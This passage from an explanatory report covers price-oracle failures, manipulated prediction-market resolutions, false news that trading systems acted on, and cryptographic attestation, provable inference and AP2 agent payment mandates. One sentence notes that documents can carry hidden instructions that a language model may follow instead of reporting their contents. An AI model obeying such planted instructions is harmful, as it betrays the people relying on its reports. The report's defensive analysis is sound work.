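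In their appeal, prosecutors say that borrowing ordinarily implies an intention to repay. They add that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and to keep a "Health Ratio above 0%" until they had repaid the loan. They also compare Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people controlled Mango's program and could pause it, as they did after the loss.

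The comparison with a bank is only partly convincing. Someone who lies to a bank's loan software does deceive the bank, but an applicant who invents a salary states something false, whereas Eisenberg's trades really took place at the prices the oracle reported. If he deceived anyone, it was by making it look as though other buyers valued MNGO that highly. That fits the manipulation charge better than the wire fraud charge, and no manipulation conviction now stands. The prosecutors' stronger point is the user guide, which is evidence of what "borrow" meant on this platform.

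The judge did reject one broad version of the argument that whatever the code allows is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's functions can help define what its own users should expect. But when conduct affected prices on other platforms, the court judged it by its impact on the wider market, regardless of those functions. Since oracles usually take their prices from other markets, a lending program's rules would rarely excuse someone who moved those prices.

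The ruling doesn't establish whether the same conduct would be wire fraud on a platform whose terms require repayment and forbid manipulation. A platform can easily write such terms, and in the *Quoine* case in Singapore the exchange lost largely because its terms didn't let it cancel the trades. But terms help only if the platform can find the borrower.

### YieldBlox and a market with almost no trading

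YieldBlox ran a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain that accepted USTRY, a token representing US Treasury debt, as collateral. On 22 February 2026 an attacker pushed the token's price from about $1.05 to $106.73 and borrowed about $10.2 million from the pool, according to Blockaid's *73% Quarantined*. Rekt's *Yieldblox* reports that the attacker had deposited about 153,000 tokens. They were worth about $160,000, but the lending program valued them at more than $16 million.

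Before the attack, the market that supplied the price had less than $1 of trading an hour, and its market maker, which normally stood ready to buy and sell, had withdrawn its offers. Reflector, the company behind the oracle, said it had "quoted correct prices", according to Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar*. Somebody did trade at that price, but it was almost no guide to what a lender could get for 153,000 tokens.

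A lender that seizes USTRY has to sell it in the token's own small market or redeem it with the issuer. The token may have looked like safe collateral because the Treasury market is one of the largest in the world. A sensible check would be to estimate how much of the token the lender could sell in a day without pushing the price down by more than, say, 5%. If the lender could sell only $50,000 worth, the pool shouldn't lend more than that against the token.

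BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) blames the pool's operator, who had chosen this price source, rather than the code of Blend, the lending service the pool ran on. That seems right, since the operator decided how much to lend based on the price. Reflector could still have helped the operator by publishing the trading volume behind each price, so the pool's software could reject prices based on almost no trading.

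The pool's safeguard rejected any price more than 10% away from the previous one. Two successive prices were false, and the second passed because it matched the first. A rule that compared each price with the previous day's median would have rejected both. So would a fixed price range, because a token backed by government debt would not ordinarily become 100 times more valuable overnight.

### Freezing the money afterwards

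The attacker soon began moving the borrowed money to exchanges and other blockchains. Stellar's own currency, XLM, has no issuer that can freeze it, but the main validators (the organisations whose computers confirm transactions) agreed to reject any transaction from the attacker's accounts. This froze about 48 million XLM, worth roughly $7.3 million. The pool's security council offered the attacker a 10% bounty for returning the money, according to Inabinet, an analyst at the newsletter Bankless.

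Depositors aren't repaid until someone returns the frozen money to them. Stellar has since added a formal freeze that allows for this. Under the Stellar Development Foundation's *Quorum Freeze (CAP-77)*, validators vote to freeze an account and can approve a specific recovery payment, such as a negotiated return, without unfreezing the rest. The foundation says this takes minutes, while an emergency software upgrade takes hours.

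The drawback is that a transfer on Stellar is now final only if the validators do not freeze it. The foundation argues that its validators are publicly known and accountable, and that anyone can see what they have frozen. It acknowledges that the validators still need to agree on when a freeze is justified. A stolen $10 million is an easy case, but it would be harder to decide whether to freeze the account of a client who had received 5,000 shares instead of 4,000 after a stock split and had sold the extra ones in good faith.

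### Ostium and Nostra

In July 2026, an attacker broke into the computers that fed prices to the trading platform Ostium and passed off false price reports as valid ones, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). The attacker then opened and closed large positions for artificial profits. Checking the liquidity of the real market wouldn't have helped, because the reports didn't come from it. Unlike YieldBlox, whose price had reached the program unaltered, Ostium needed better protection for the path between the market and the program.

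Two months later the lending service Nostra lost about $3.5 million after its oracle valued Nostra's own token at about 8,306 times the real price. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) cites an independent reconstruction that valued the collateral at about $421. Pragma, the oracle's operator, says it had warned Nostra that this price feed was high-risk. In March 2025, Nostra's oracle had already overstated the prices of two other tokens about threefold, and Nostra had admitted that it had no fallback source.

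YieldBlox, Ostium and Nostra together lost about $37 million in 2026. This sum covers only three cases, so it is a minimum for that year's losses from oracle failures of all kinds. The Stellar Development Foundation mentions much larger thefts of over $120 million from Balancer in November 2025 and more than $280 million from Drift since then, but it cites them as examples of slow emergency responses and doesn't attribute either to an oracle.

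### How UMA decides a disputed bet

Prices at least come from trades, but Polymarket's oracle, UMA, has to report other facts about the world. When people disagree about those facts, it reports the result of a vote.

A proposer puts down a deposit, called a bond, which is typically $750. The challenge period was two hours for the 2024 US presidential election (Fortune, 2024). If nobody objects, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the proposal by posting their own bond. On Polymarket, a first challenge normally restarts the process with a new proposal, and a second sends the question to holders of UMA's token. They vote in proportion to the tokens they have committed, and the side that loses forfeits its bond.

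A $750 bond discourages careless proposals, but it is small compared with the sums at stake. If a false outcome would earn its proposer $100,000, even a 1% chance that nobody challenges it is worth $1,000. The bond can also discourage honest challenges, because a trader with $500 in the market has little reason to risk $750 defending it. The system therefore depends on someone with more money at stake checking each proposal, and on voters resolving disputes correctly.

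### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in bets, on whether Donald Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. The implied probability rose from 9% to 100%, according to Cryptonewz (2025), and the market settled as "Yes" on 25 March even though no agreement existed. The two countries did not sign one until 30 April.

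Suspicion fell on a "whale", someone who holds many UMA tokens. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cites a report by Wu Blockchain, a cryptocurrency news service, that one holder used three wallets to cast 5 million votes, about 25% of the total.

That is a large share, but it isn't a majority. If a simple majority was enough, holders of at least another 25% of the votes must also have chosen "Yes". The whale needed only a third of the remaining votes, so "No" could win only with more than two thirds of them.

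UMA's incentives may have made that harder. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their tokens. The penalty is meant to make people check the facts, and it works well if voters expect each other to vote honestly. But a voter who expects a large token holder to vote "Yes" has a financial reason to do the same, even if the facts point to "No".

Polymarket conceded that a market about Ukraine had "resolved against the expectations of our users", in a statement quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. It also said the market had settled too soon. It promised clearer rules but refused refunds, saying this wasn't a "market failure".

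The best argument for leaving the result alone is that traders had accepted UMA's vote as the way to settle disputes. If Polymarket overruled votes it disliked, traders would have to predict its decisions as well as UMA's. That is a good reason not to reverse a close call, such as whether Volodymyr Zelensky's jacket was a suit, but a much weaker one here, because Polymarket itself acknowledged that nobody had confirmed a deal. Polymarket could have let the result stand and still compensated the losing traders from its own funds, much as Aave proposed to compensate its borrowers from its treasury.

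In August 2025 UMA's token holders restricted outcome proposals for Polymarket to a list of approved addresses, mostly belonging to people with a record of accurate proposals. That should reduce premature or careless proposals. It doesn't change who votes on disputes, so a large token holder would have as much influence as before.

In December 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. The company had opened it to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch, as Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes. The question went to a vote. The facts were already known, so more evidence wouldn't have settled the dispute, but a clearer definition of "launch" in the original contract might have.

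### Using several sources

Lending programs often combine prices from several markets to reduce the effect of a false price. The size of the reduction depends on how they combine them. If two markets report $1 and a third reports $1,000, the average is $334, but the median is still $1. With only two sources, the median equals the average. If the two prices disagree, the software can't identify which is wrong, so it should stop lending until somebody finds out.

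At Nostra, the oracle apparently blended a false quote with a sound one. A rule that rejected prices when sources differed widely would have stopped the loan. Using several sources gave Mango less protection, because Eisenberg was accused of manipulating MNGO on more than one outside platform. For USTRY, the value of the Treasury debt behind the token would have been a useful second source, since another thin market for the same token could have failed in the same way.

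The main drawback of pausing when price sources disagree is that it would delay liquidations in a real crash, when prices on different markets can briefly diverge. The circuit breaker proposed for Aave has the same drawback. One compromise is to block new loans during a disagreement while letting borrowers repay old ones and add collateral.

### Averaging prices over time

Averaging prices over a period reduces the effect of a brief false price, but it also delays the response to a genuine change. The table gives two simple cases in which each minute's price has equal weight.

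| Averaging period | A $1 token stands at $100 for five minutes | Ten minutes after a real fall from $100 to $70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $100 | $70 |
| 1 hour | $9.25 | $95 |
| 24 hours | $1.34 | $99.79 |

A lender using the 24-hour average would be fairly safe from the false price, but after the real fall it would still lend as if the $70 asset were worth $99.79.

YieldBlox's oracle used a five-minute average of prices, weighted by volume. That works in a busy market, where one odd trade is a small part of the total. When hardly anyone else is trading, one trade can determine almost the whole average, so an oracle like this needs a minimum volume as well as a minimum time.

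Averages also give little protection against a very large error. The inflated price at Nostra appeared within an 11-minute window. If it lasted the full 11 minutes, a 24-hour average would have been about 64 times the true price (1 + 8,305 × 11 ÷ 1,440). A one-hour median would not have been affected, because the false price filled less than half the hour. But after a real crash, a one-hour median can stay at the old price for half an hour.

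### Capping exposure

A cap on borrowing against a token limits the loss from a false price. If YieldBlox had allowed at most $100,000 of borrowing against USTRY, it would have lost at most $100,000. At Nostra, third-party trackers valued the token's entire circulating supply at about $550,000, so the $3.5 million loan was more than six times that value. A cap of 10% of the supply's value, or $55,000, would have prevented over 98% of the loss.

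The cap has to apply to the money lent. A limit on how many tokens a borrower can deposit is weaker, because 10,000 USTRY at the false price would still have counted as more than $1 million of collateral. The cap also shouldn't rise automatically with the price, or a false price will raise it.

Caps exclude honest borrowers, especially those who hold new or small tokens, and reduce the interest lenders earn. That tradeoff is reasonable for tokens the lender couldn't sell anyway.

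Keeping funds separate has a similar effect. The loss at YieldBlox stayed within one pool, and Ostium kept traders' collateral in different contracts from the vault that the attacker emptied. An hourly limit on payouts from that vault would probably have reduced Ostium's loss too, though traders with large genuine profits would sometimes have had to wait.

### Allowing time to object

A challenge period costs little in a prediction market. Fortune reported that the 2024 presidential contract had grown to $3.6 billion. Even if winners had been waiting for the full amount, at 5% a year they would have lost about $41,000 in interest over two hours, or about $1 million over two days.

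Lending programs can't make every borrower wait two hours, since people often borrow to act quickly. They could delay only loans that are large compared with the collateral's usual trading volume. That rule would have delayed the $10 million loan at YieldBlox, and somebody might have noticed within an hour that a Treasury token was priced at $106. Mango and Nostra would have had the same chance to stop their loans.

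The minerals market had a challenge period, and people objected, but the vote confirmed the wrong answer. More time before the vote could have helped. A market can reasonably pay out early on "Yes" if the event has plainly happened. If somebody disputes that, the operator could hold the payout until the deadline in the contract. Here that would have delayed the payout by six days, and by 31 March it would have been clear there was no deal.

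## False and altered text that machines acted on

In the minerals market, anyone could check that no agreement existed, but the vote still produced the wrong result. A false published record is a different problem, because even an accurate reading of it will repeat the error. The two best-known cases predate language models.

### An old bankruptcy story with a new date

On 10 December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. The article stayed in the online archive of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper with the same owner, long after United had recovered.

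At one in the morning on Sunday 7 September 2008, the *Sun-Sentinel*'s website automatically added a link to a December 2002 story about United Airlines to its list of most viewed business stories. *Tribune Findings on United Airlines Story From December 2002*, a press release from the newspaper's owner reposted on a pilots' forum by BoredwLife (2008), attributes this to traffic. A small number of visits may have been enough at that hour.

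Google's crawler, which collects pages for Google News, found the link at 1:36 a.m. The article had no dateline, but the newspaper's page displayed the current date above it. Google's software therefore indexed the story as new, according to the company's explanation in *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008).

The story stayed there for more than 33 hours. On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter about troubled companies, ran a routine search for "bankruptcy 2008" and found it. The reporter thought it was new because of the date and because the same page mentioned a current hurricane, the newsletter's publisher said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008). The reporter posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which traders use for news and prices.

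Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what happened next:

| Eastern time, 8 September | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The newsletter posts its summary | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
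| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg calls the story a mistake | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The price reached its low before the headline appeared, so the early sellers were probably reacting to the newsletter's summary or to each other's sales. The study doesn't establish how many of the early sellers were programs.

The newspaper's owner complained that nobody who passed the story on had read it. The article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, when United was trading at around $12, and the reader comments below it were from 2002. This is a fair criticism of the reporter, but not of Google's software, which searched for a date and used the one it found.

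Nasdaq let the trades stand, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). Someone who sold 1,000 shares at the low received $3,000 and needed about $11,250 to buy them back when trading resumed.

### A full recovery, but a slow one

United's shares closed 11.2% below the previous session's price, although anyone could have learned hours earlier that the story was false. To estimate how much of this fall the story caused, Carvalho and colleagues modelled what the price would have been without it. Their model used movements in the US stock market, airline shares worldwide and the oil price, which together explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns.

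For the rest of that week, the shares traded on average 19% below the model's estimate. They reached the estimate on 16 September, the seventh trading session counting the day of the story. From then up to 24 September, the gap averaged 0.3%.

The price recovered fully, but not as soon as the story was corrected. The researchers checked whether the delay could be explained by thinner trading, doubts about the quality of information on United, or the banking crisis (Lehman Brothers failed a week after the story), but the data supported none of these. This was one company in an extraordinary week, so other news about United may have played some part.

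The story also hurt the shares of companies it didn't mention. Four other large US airlines were down 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest that morning and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%.

### The false Associated Press post

On 23 April 2013, someone took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The post appeared at 1:07 p.m. according to KQED, or 1:08 according to the Press Herald. Stocks fell for two minutes, the Press Herald reports, and the S&P 500 lost about 1%, or $136.5 billion by Reuters' figures. The AP quickly announced that its account had been hijacked, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen.

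Many accounts blame the fall on programs that read the news and trade on it. Such programs existed, and Carrier Management (2013) describes a small but growing industry of firms that searched Twitter for information traders could use. Two days after the fall, Gandel (2013) asked in *Tweet Retreat* whether "high-frequency reading" had caused it.

The evidence that machines acted on the false tweet is circumstantial. Some traders told Reuters that automated trading was responsible. Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, describes research by Tero Karppi at the University at Buffalo and attributes the fall in prices to algorithms because of its speed. But a person can read a one-line post and sell within seconds, and many trading programs follow falling prices without reading any news. An SEC commissioner said at the time that the agency was looking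 into the episode, but none of these accounts traces the selling to particular programs. News-reading software probably contributed to the fall, but it is not known how much.

The post really did come from the agency's account, so proof of its origin would not have exposed it.

### An edited map of the war in Ukraine

A false report can directly determine the payout in a prediction market, whereas it affects a trading market through the decisions of many buyers and sellers.

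In November 2025, traders on Polymarket could bet on whether Russia would capture a road junction in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the end of 15 November. The answer would be "Yes" if any part of the junction was shaded red on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation. The result would stand even if Russia later lost the junction.

404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported that a map of the front line in Ukraine showed a Russian advance on a town, a Polymarket bet paid out, and the advance then vanished from the map. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, which staff removed before the next day's work began. 404 Media gives an earlier time for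 the change, just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington.

Some winners made as much as 33,000%, or $33,000 on a $100 bet, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The magazine also reports that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and cites one unnamed source who said ISW had fired the person. ISW has not confirmed the firing, and nobody has published evidence that whoever edited the map had bet on it or taken money.

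The contract excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", which arguably covers an edit that lasted one night. But the exclusion helps only if someone identifies the error before the payout. ISW now puts a note on the map while staff are changing it and another when the day's changes are final. A program that settles bets from the map could wait for the final note, although an insider might be able to add that too.

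### Pressure on a journalist

On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile exploded in a forested area outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported the impact in a short item. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count as strikes under its terms.

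Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, reports that strangers then asked him to change the item to say that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change. Finally, a man threatened Fabian and mentioned Fabian's family, saying that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000.

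Fabian refused and went to the police. The Washington Post said it had reviewed one of the messages (*A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*, 2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

### A warm evening at one Paris sensor

Polymarket also took bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, measured at a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026 the station recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon, and then the temperature began to fall. That evening the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A similar jump had set the day's high on 6 April. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million.

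One trader made a $21,398 profit on a $119 bet on the 15 April contract and later deleted the account, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). NPR also cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps that found no other station in the area had recorded the jump.

The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. This strongly supports the suspicion, but nobody has publicly established who did it or how. Such interference can put flights at risk as well as bets, because pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same readings.

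### Why a decisive source becomes a target

ISW drew its map for people following the war, and the airport station served aviation. Both had earned trust when almost nobody could profit from falsifying them. Once a contract makes such a source decisive, a small change to it can be worth a large part of the money at stake. Bettors facing a $900,000 loss would have come out ahead by paying $100,000 to have one word corrected in Fabian's item, a change that would ordinarily be worth nothing to anyone.

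The publisher gets none of this money and has no extra budget for security. It may not have agreed to the role, and ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps in betting. Anyone who wants to manipulate the outcome can read in the contract exactly what to change and by when. A lending program that takes its price from one small market has a similar weakness.

Polymarket responded to the Paris case by switching to a weather station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. This avoids the suspect sensor, but the bets still depend on a single sensor. Other automatic payouts can have the same problem. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who helped expose the false readings, was watching the original station because his firm certifies insurance that pays out when the weather meets set conditions, without proof of loss.

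Text can also carry hidden instructions aimed at the language model that reads it, and a model may follow them instead of reporting the document's contents.

### Several outlets, one report

After the Paris case, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called for such markets to use the median of at least three independent sources, according to Blockport's *Buterin Urges ‘Median-of-3’ After Paris Weather Tampering*. This would work well for temperatures. If two other stations had peaked at 18.4°C and 18.6°C on 15 April, the median would have been 18.6°C whether the airport recorded 18.8°C or 21.9°C. Accurate stations can still differ by a degree, so the contract would have to define Paris's temperature as the median from the start.

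It would be harder with the war map. Polymarket's contract named a rival map, DeepStateMap, but only as a substitute if ISW's was unavailable. Requiring both maps to show the junction in red would have made a false "Yes" harder to produce, but it would have produced a false "No" if Russia had taken the junction and one map was a day late.

Sources are independent only if they learned the fact separately. By one Monday morning in 2008, a report of United's bankruptcy was on a newspaper's website, on Google News and in a newsletter's summary, and it soon appeared on Bloomberg. Software that counted outlets would have found four, all repeating one article from 2002. One of the bettors who wrote to Fabian complained that another publication was already quoting Fabian's report. If that report had been wrong, the other publication would have repeated the mistake. Independent confirmation of the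 strike came from the rescue services, the military and video of the explosion.

A program can trace each report back to its origin and count reports with the same origin once. Sometimes this leaves only one source. This is usually the case with a stock split, because only the company can announce it. A bank can then ask the company's transfer agent whether the split is real, preferably using contact details it already holds and not those in the announcement.

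### Dates that belong to the page

A simple date check would have passed the United story because the page showed a current date. The software needed the date of the event, which the article didn't give. Leaving the field empty and escalating the story would have been safer than using the page's date.

Comparing a story with older text is a stronger check. The newspaper's owner said Google's crawler had visited the same article at the same address many times, including the week before. Google said its News service had first crawled the story that Sunday. Both statements could be true if Google's search engine and news service kept separate records. In that case, Google already had the evidence that the story was old.

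A bank's software could make the same mistake with corporate actions. If it took last year's four-for-one split for a new one, it would raise a client's holding from 4,000 shares to 16,000. The software could catch this by searching its past events for the same security and ratio. But no date check would have caught the Associated Press post, the edited map or the Paris readings, because all of them were new.

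### Waiting for a correction

A short wait would have prevented most of the harm from the false Associated Press post, which the agency disowned within minutes. Traders dislike waiting because if the post is true, slower sellers get worse prices. A bank processing a dividend due in three weeks doesn't need to act before others and can wait a day.

How long a system should wait before acting on a report depends on when people who could spot an error see it. The old story about United stayed uncorrected on Google News for more than 33 hours because few such people had seen it. Once it reached Bloomberg's terminals, United's denial appeared there within 23 minutes. A system that accepted any story more than a day old would have accepted this one. It would be better to measure the wait from when a report reaches people with a reason to object, such as the company itself.

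If waiting had been the only safeguard in the Paris sensor case, the delay would have had to be long. Polymarket changed stations on 19 April, 13 days after the first suspicious reading. Comparing the reading with those from nearby stations could have exposed the jump the same evening.

Delay can also help people who want to change the record. Fabian's report was accurate when he published it, and bettors spent the next five days trying to make him alter it. If he had given in, a system that accepted any later correction would have rewarded them, and one with weak checks might have accepted the forged email. Corrections therefore need the same independent confirmation as the original report.

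## What cryptographic attestation proves

If Emanuel Fabian routinely signed his messages with a secret key, the forged email in which he appeared to change his report would have failed a signature check. Such a signature is one kind of attestation, a signed statement or cryptographic proof that something specific is true of a piece of data, its source or its processing. Other kinds can show which model read a document or whether a customer authorised a payment. All of these attestations can be valid even when the model has misunderstood the document.

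### Signed announcements

To sign announcements, a company creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Its software computes the hash of an announcement and combines it with the private key to make a signature. A bank computes the hash of the copy it received and uses the public key to check the signature, which takes a fraction of a second. If someone has changed "four-for-one" to "five-for-one", the check fails.

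Unlike the hash that Chainlink's system takes of each incoming file, a valid signature links the file to the company. The bank still has to trust that the public key belongs to the company, usually because a certificate authority has vouched for it, and that nobody has stolen the private key.

A signature is valid even if the document contains a mistake. If the company's lawyers write "five-for-one" when the board approved a four-for-one stock split, the bank receives an incorrect announcement with a valid signature. Signatures also remain valid on old documents. If the *Chicago Tribune* had signed its 2002 story about United's bankruptcy, the signature would still have verified in 2008. A signed date would have shown the story's age, but only to software that checked the date.

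### Proving what a website displayed

Most web pages carry no digital signature. When a browser opens a secure page, the server proves its identity to the browser, and the two encrypt their messages with shared keys. A saved copy of the page can't prove to anyone else what the server sent, because the browser's user could have used those keys to fabricate it.

Web provenance proofs solve this with a third party. In one common design, the user's computer and a notary each hold part of the browser's keys, so the user can't forge the server's reply alone. The notary signs a record of the encrypted exchange, and the user then reveals the relevant part of the page. Anyone who relies on the proof must trust that the notary and the user haven't colluded. The calculation shared between the user's computer and the notary also slows the download.

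Chaos Labs' *Edge Proofs* announced an oracle of this type for a 2024 US presidential election market run by the trading firm Wintermute. The operator names trusted news outlets in advance and proves that an article came from one of them unaltered. A language model then extracts the winner, and several computers must agree on the result. The announcement left the proof technique for later posts, so readers cannot judge from it how much they would have to trust the notary or its equivalent.

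Chaos Labs acknowledges that such oracles are not "arbiters of truth", and its own example of Venezuela's 2024 presidential election shows why. The electoral commission declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition published its own results and claimed victory. A provenance proof could have certified both sets of results as genuine publications. UMA's voters chose the opposition's candidate, but a provenance proof could not have established whether they were right.

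The same kind of proof would have certified the unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map, because the edit did appear on the institute's website. But it would also have preserved evidence of the edit after staff removed it.

### Letting issuers publish the data

An issuer could also publish the split as signed structured data, so that no model would need to read the announcement. Companies listed in the United States already tag the figures in their financial statements so that software can read them. For splits, the Swift message standards have one field for new shares per old share and another for additional shares per existing share. A company announcing the four-for-one split would enter 4 in the first and 3 in the second, and a bank's software could check that the two numbers are consistent.

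This leaves interpretation to the company, which knows what its board decided. But a clerk there can still enter 3 in the wrong field, and every bank would then accept the error with the company's signature on it. The structured record could also contradict the legal notice, so the rules would have to state which one prevails.

The harder problem is that thousands of issuers would have to do extra work, while banks and brokers would get most of the savings. Chainlink takes a partial step by letting issuing agents supply missing fields. If the agent supplied the whole record, a language model could still compare it with the prose and escalate any difference, so a misreading would cause a delay instead of a wrong payment.

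### Secure hardware

A bank that has a genuine document may also want proof that the approved model processed it. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to prevent the computer's operator from inspecting or changing it. The chip hashes the program as it loads, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The bank compares this hash with that of the program it approved. If the program also signs its input and output, the bank can tell that the approved program produced that output from that document.

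The attestation report covers only what the chip has measured. If the prompt is outside the protected program, an operator could change "find the number of new shares per old share" to "find the number of additional shares", and the attestation report would look the same.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial models, cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip. Protection reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time. The slowdown is modest, but the bank must trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, as well as the chip's resistance to leaking secrets. The method also ties the bank to particular chips.

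In 2025, academic researchers defeated attestation on certain Intel and AMD server processors. Both manufacturers replied that the protections were not designed to stop attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a bank that runs the chips in its own guarded building, but it is less reassuring when the bank wants to check on an outside company, because that company has physical access to its own machines.

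### Proofs of model inference

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights without necessarily revealing them. It then runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. A proof that also hides the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

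Interest in these proofs goes beyond finance. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't currently tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money, or whether an attacker has altered the reply. Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a rival system and compared it with FlashProve. The proving time for a single FlashProve token comes from *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026).

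| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Time to prove, on one chip | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 92.5 seconds for a sequence of 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Size of the proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
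| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest model anyone has demonstrated such a proof for, though it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). FlashProve is faster per request when it handles requests in batches. At the rate Solberg reports, 24 prompts take about 220 seconds, or nine seconds each. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

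The cost and delay of a proof are acceptable for corporate actions. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, and most corporate actions can wait 90 seconds for a proof. Document length is a bigger obstacle. Vodafone's 51-page report, which the models failed on in Chainlink's first test, would be about 30,000 tokens at 600 a page. The longest sequence Solberg reports has 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds to prove.

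Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary models round differently on different machines. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Whole-number versions of two other models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on knowledge and arithmetic benchmarks, so many of the differences may be harmless. A bank should still measure errors on the version whose output it will receive, since results for the ordinary version may not carry over.

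Song proposes leaving the ordinary model unchanged and checking random samples of its work. This would catch a provider that had switched to a cheaper model, but under the default settings a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Changing the ratio from 4 to 3 in a 200-token record alters 0.5% of the tokens. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the design's protection, so a bank would need another safeguard for the finished record.

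Models with public weights can be verified with less computation. In Merbaum and colleagues' method, the server does the large multiplications, and the customer's computer checks them and does the rest. A laptop using this method produced 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from the same 400-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks values along a path through the network. It took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation by a much smaller model, while an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof.

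If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment and confirm which model it represents. Otherwise, customers have to trust that the provider committed to the model it advertises. In either case, a proof that the model correctly computed the output "3" from its weights is valid even if the right answer is 4.

### Signed permission to pay

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025, is meant to show that a person authorised a purchase by an AI agent. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to sign them. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign it. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance and the agent later signs the purchase.

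*Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, a guide by the payment processor Worldline, gives the example of a customer who wants to buy new sneakers for less than €250 as soon as they go on sale. Under version 0.2 of the protocol, the agent drafts "open" mandates containing these limits. The customer approves them on a trusted screen, which must not use a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

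When the sneakers go on sale, the shop signs a description of the order. The agent puts the order's hash into "closed" mandates, signs them with its own key and sends them with the customer's signed limits. The shop checks the order against the limits. Separately, the company that holds the customer's payment details checks the payment before releasing those details. It must use fixed code for this check, even if it also uses language models. Signed receipts then record whether each party accepted or rejected the purchase.

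A price of €260 would fail, but a pair in the wrong size would pass if the customer's limits didn't mention size. The agent also drafts the limits, so it could misread "€250" as "€2,500" and leave the customer to notice before signing. The customer therefore has to review the model's work, and is in much the same position as Citibank's approver.

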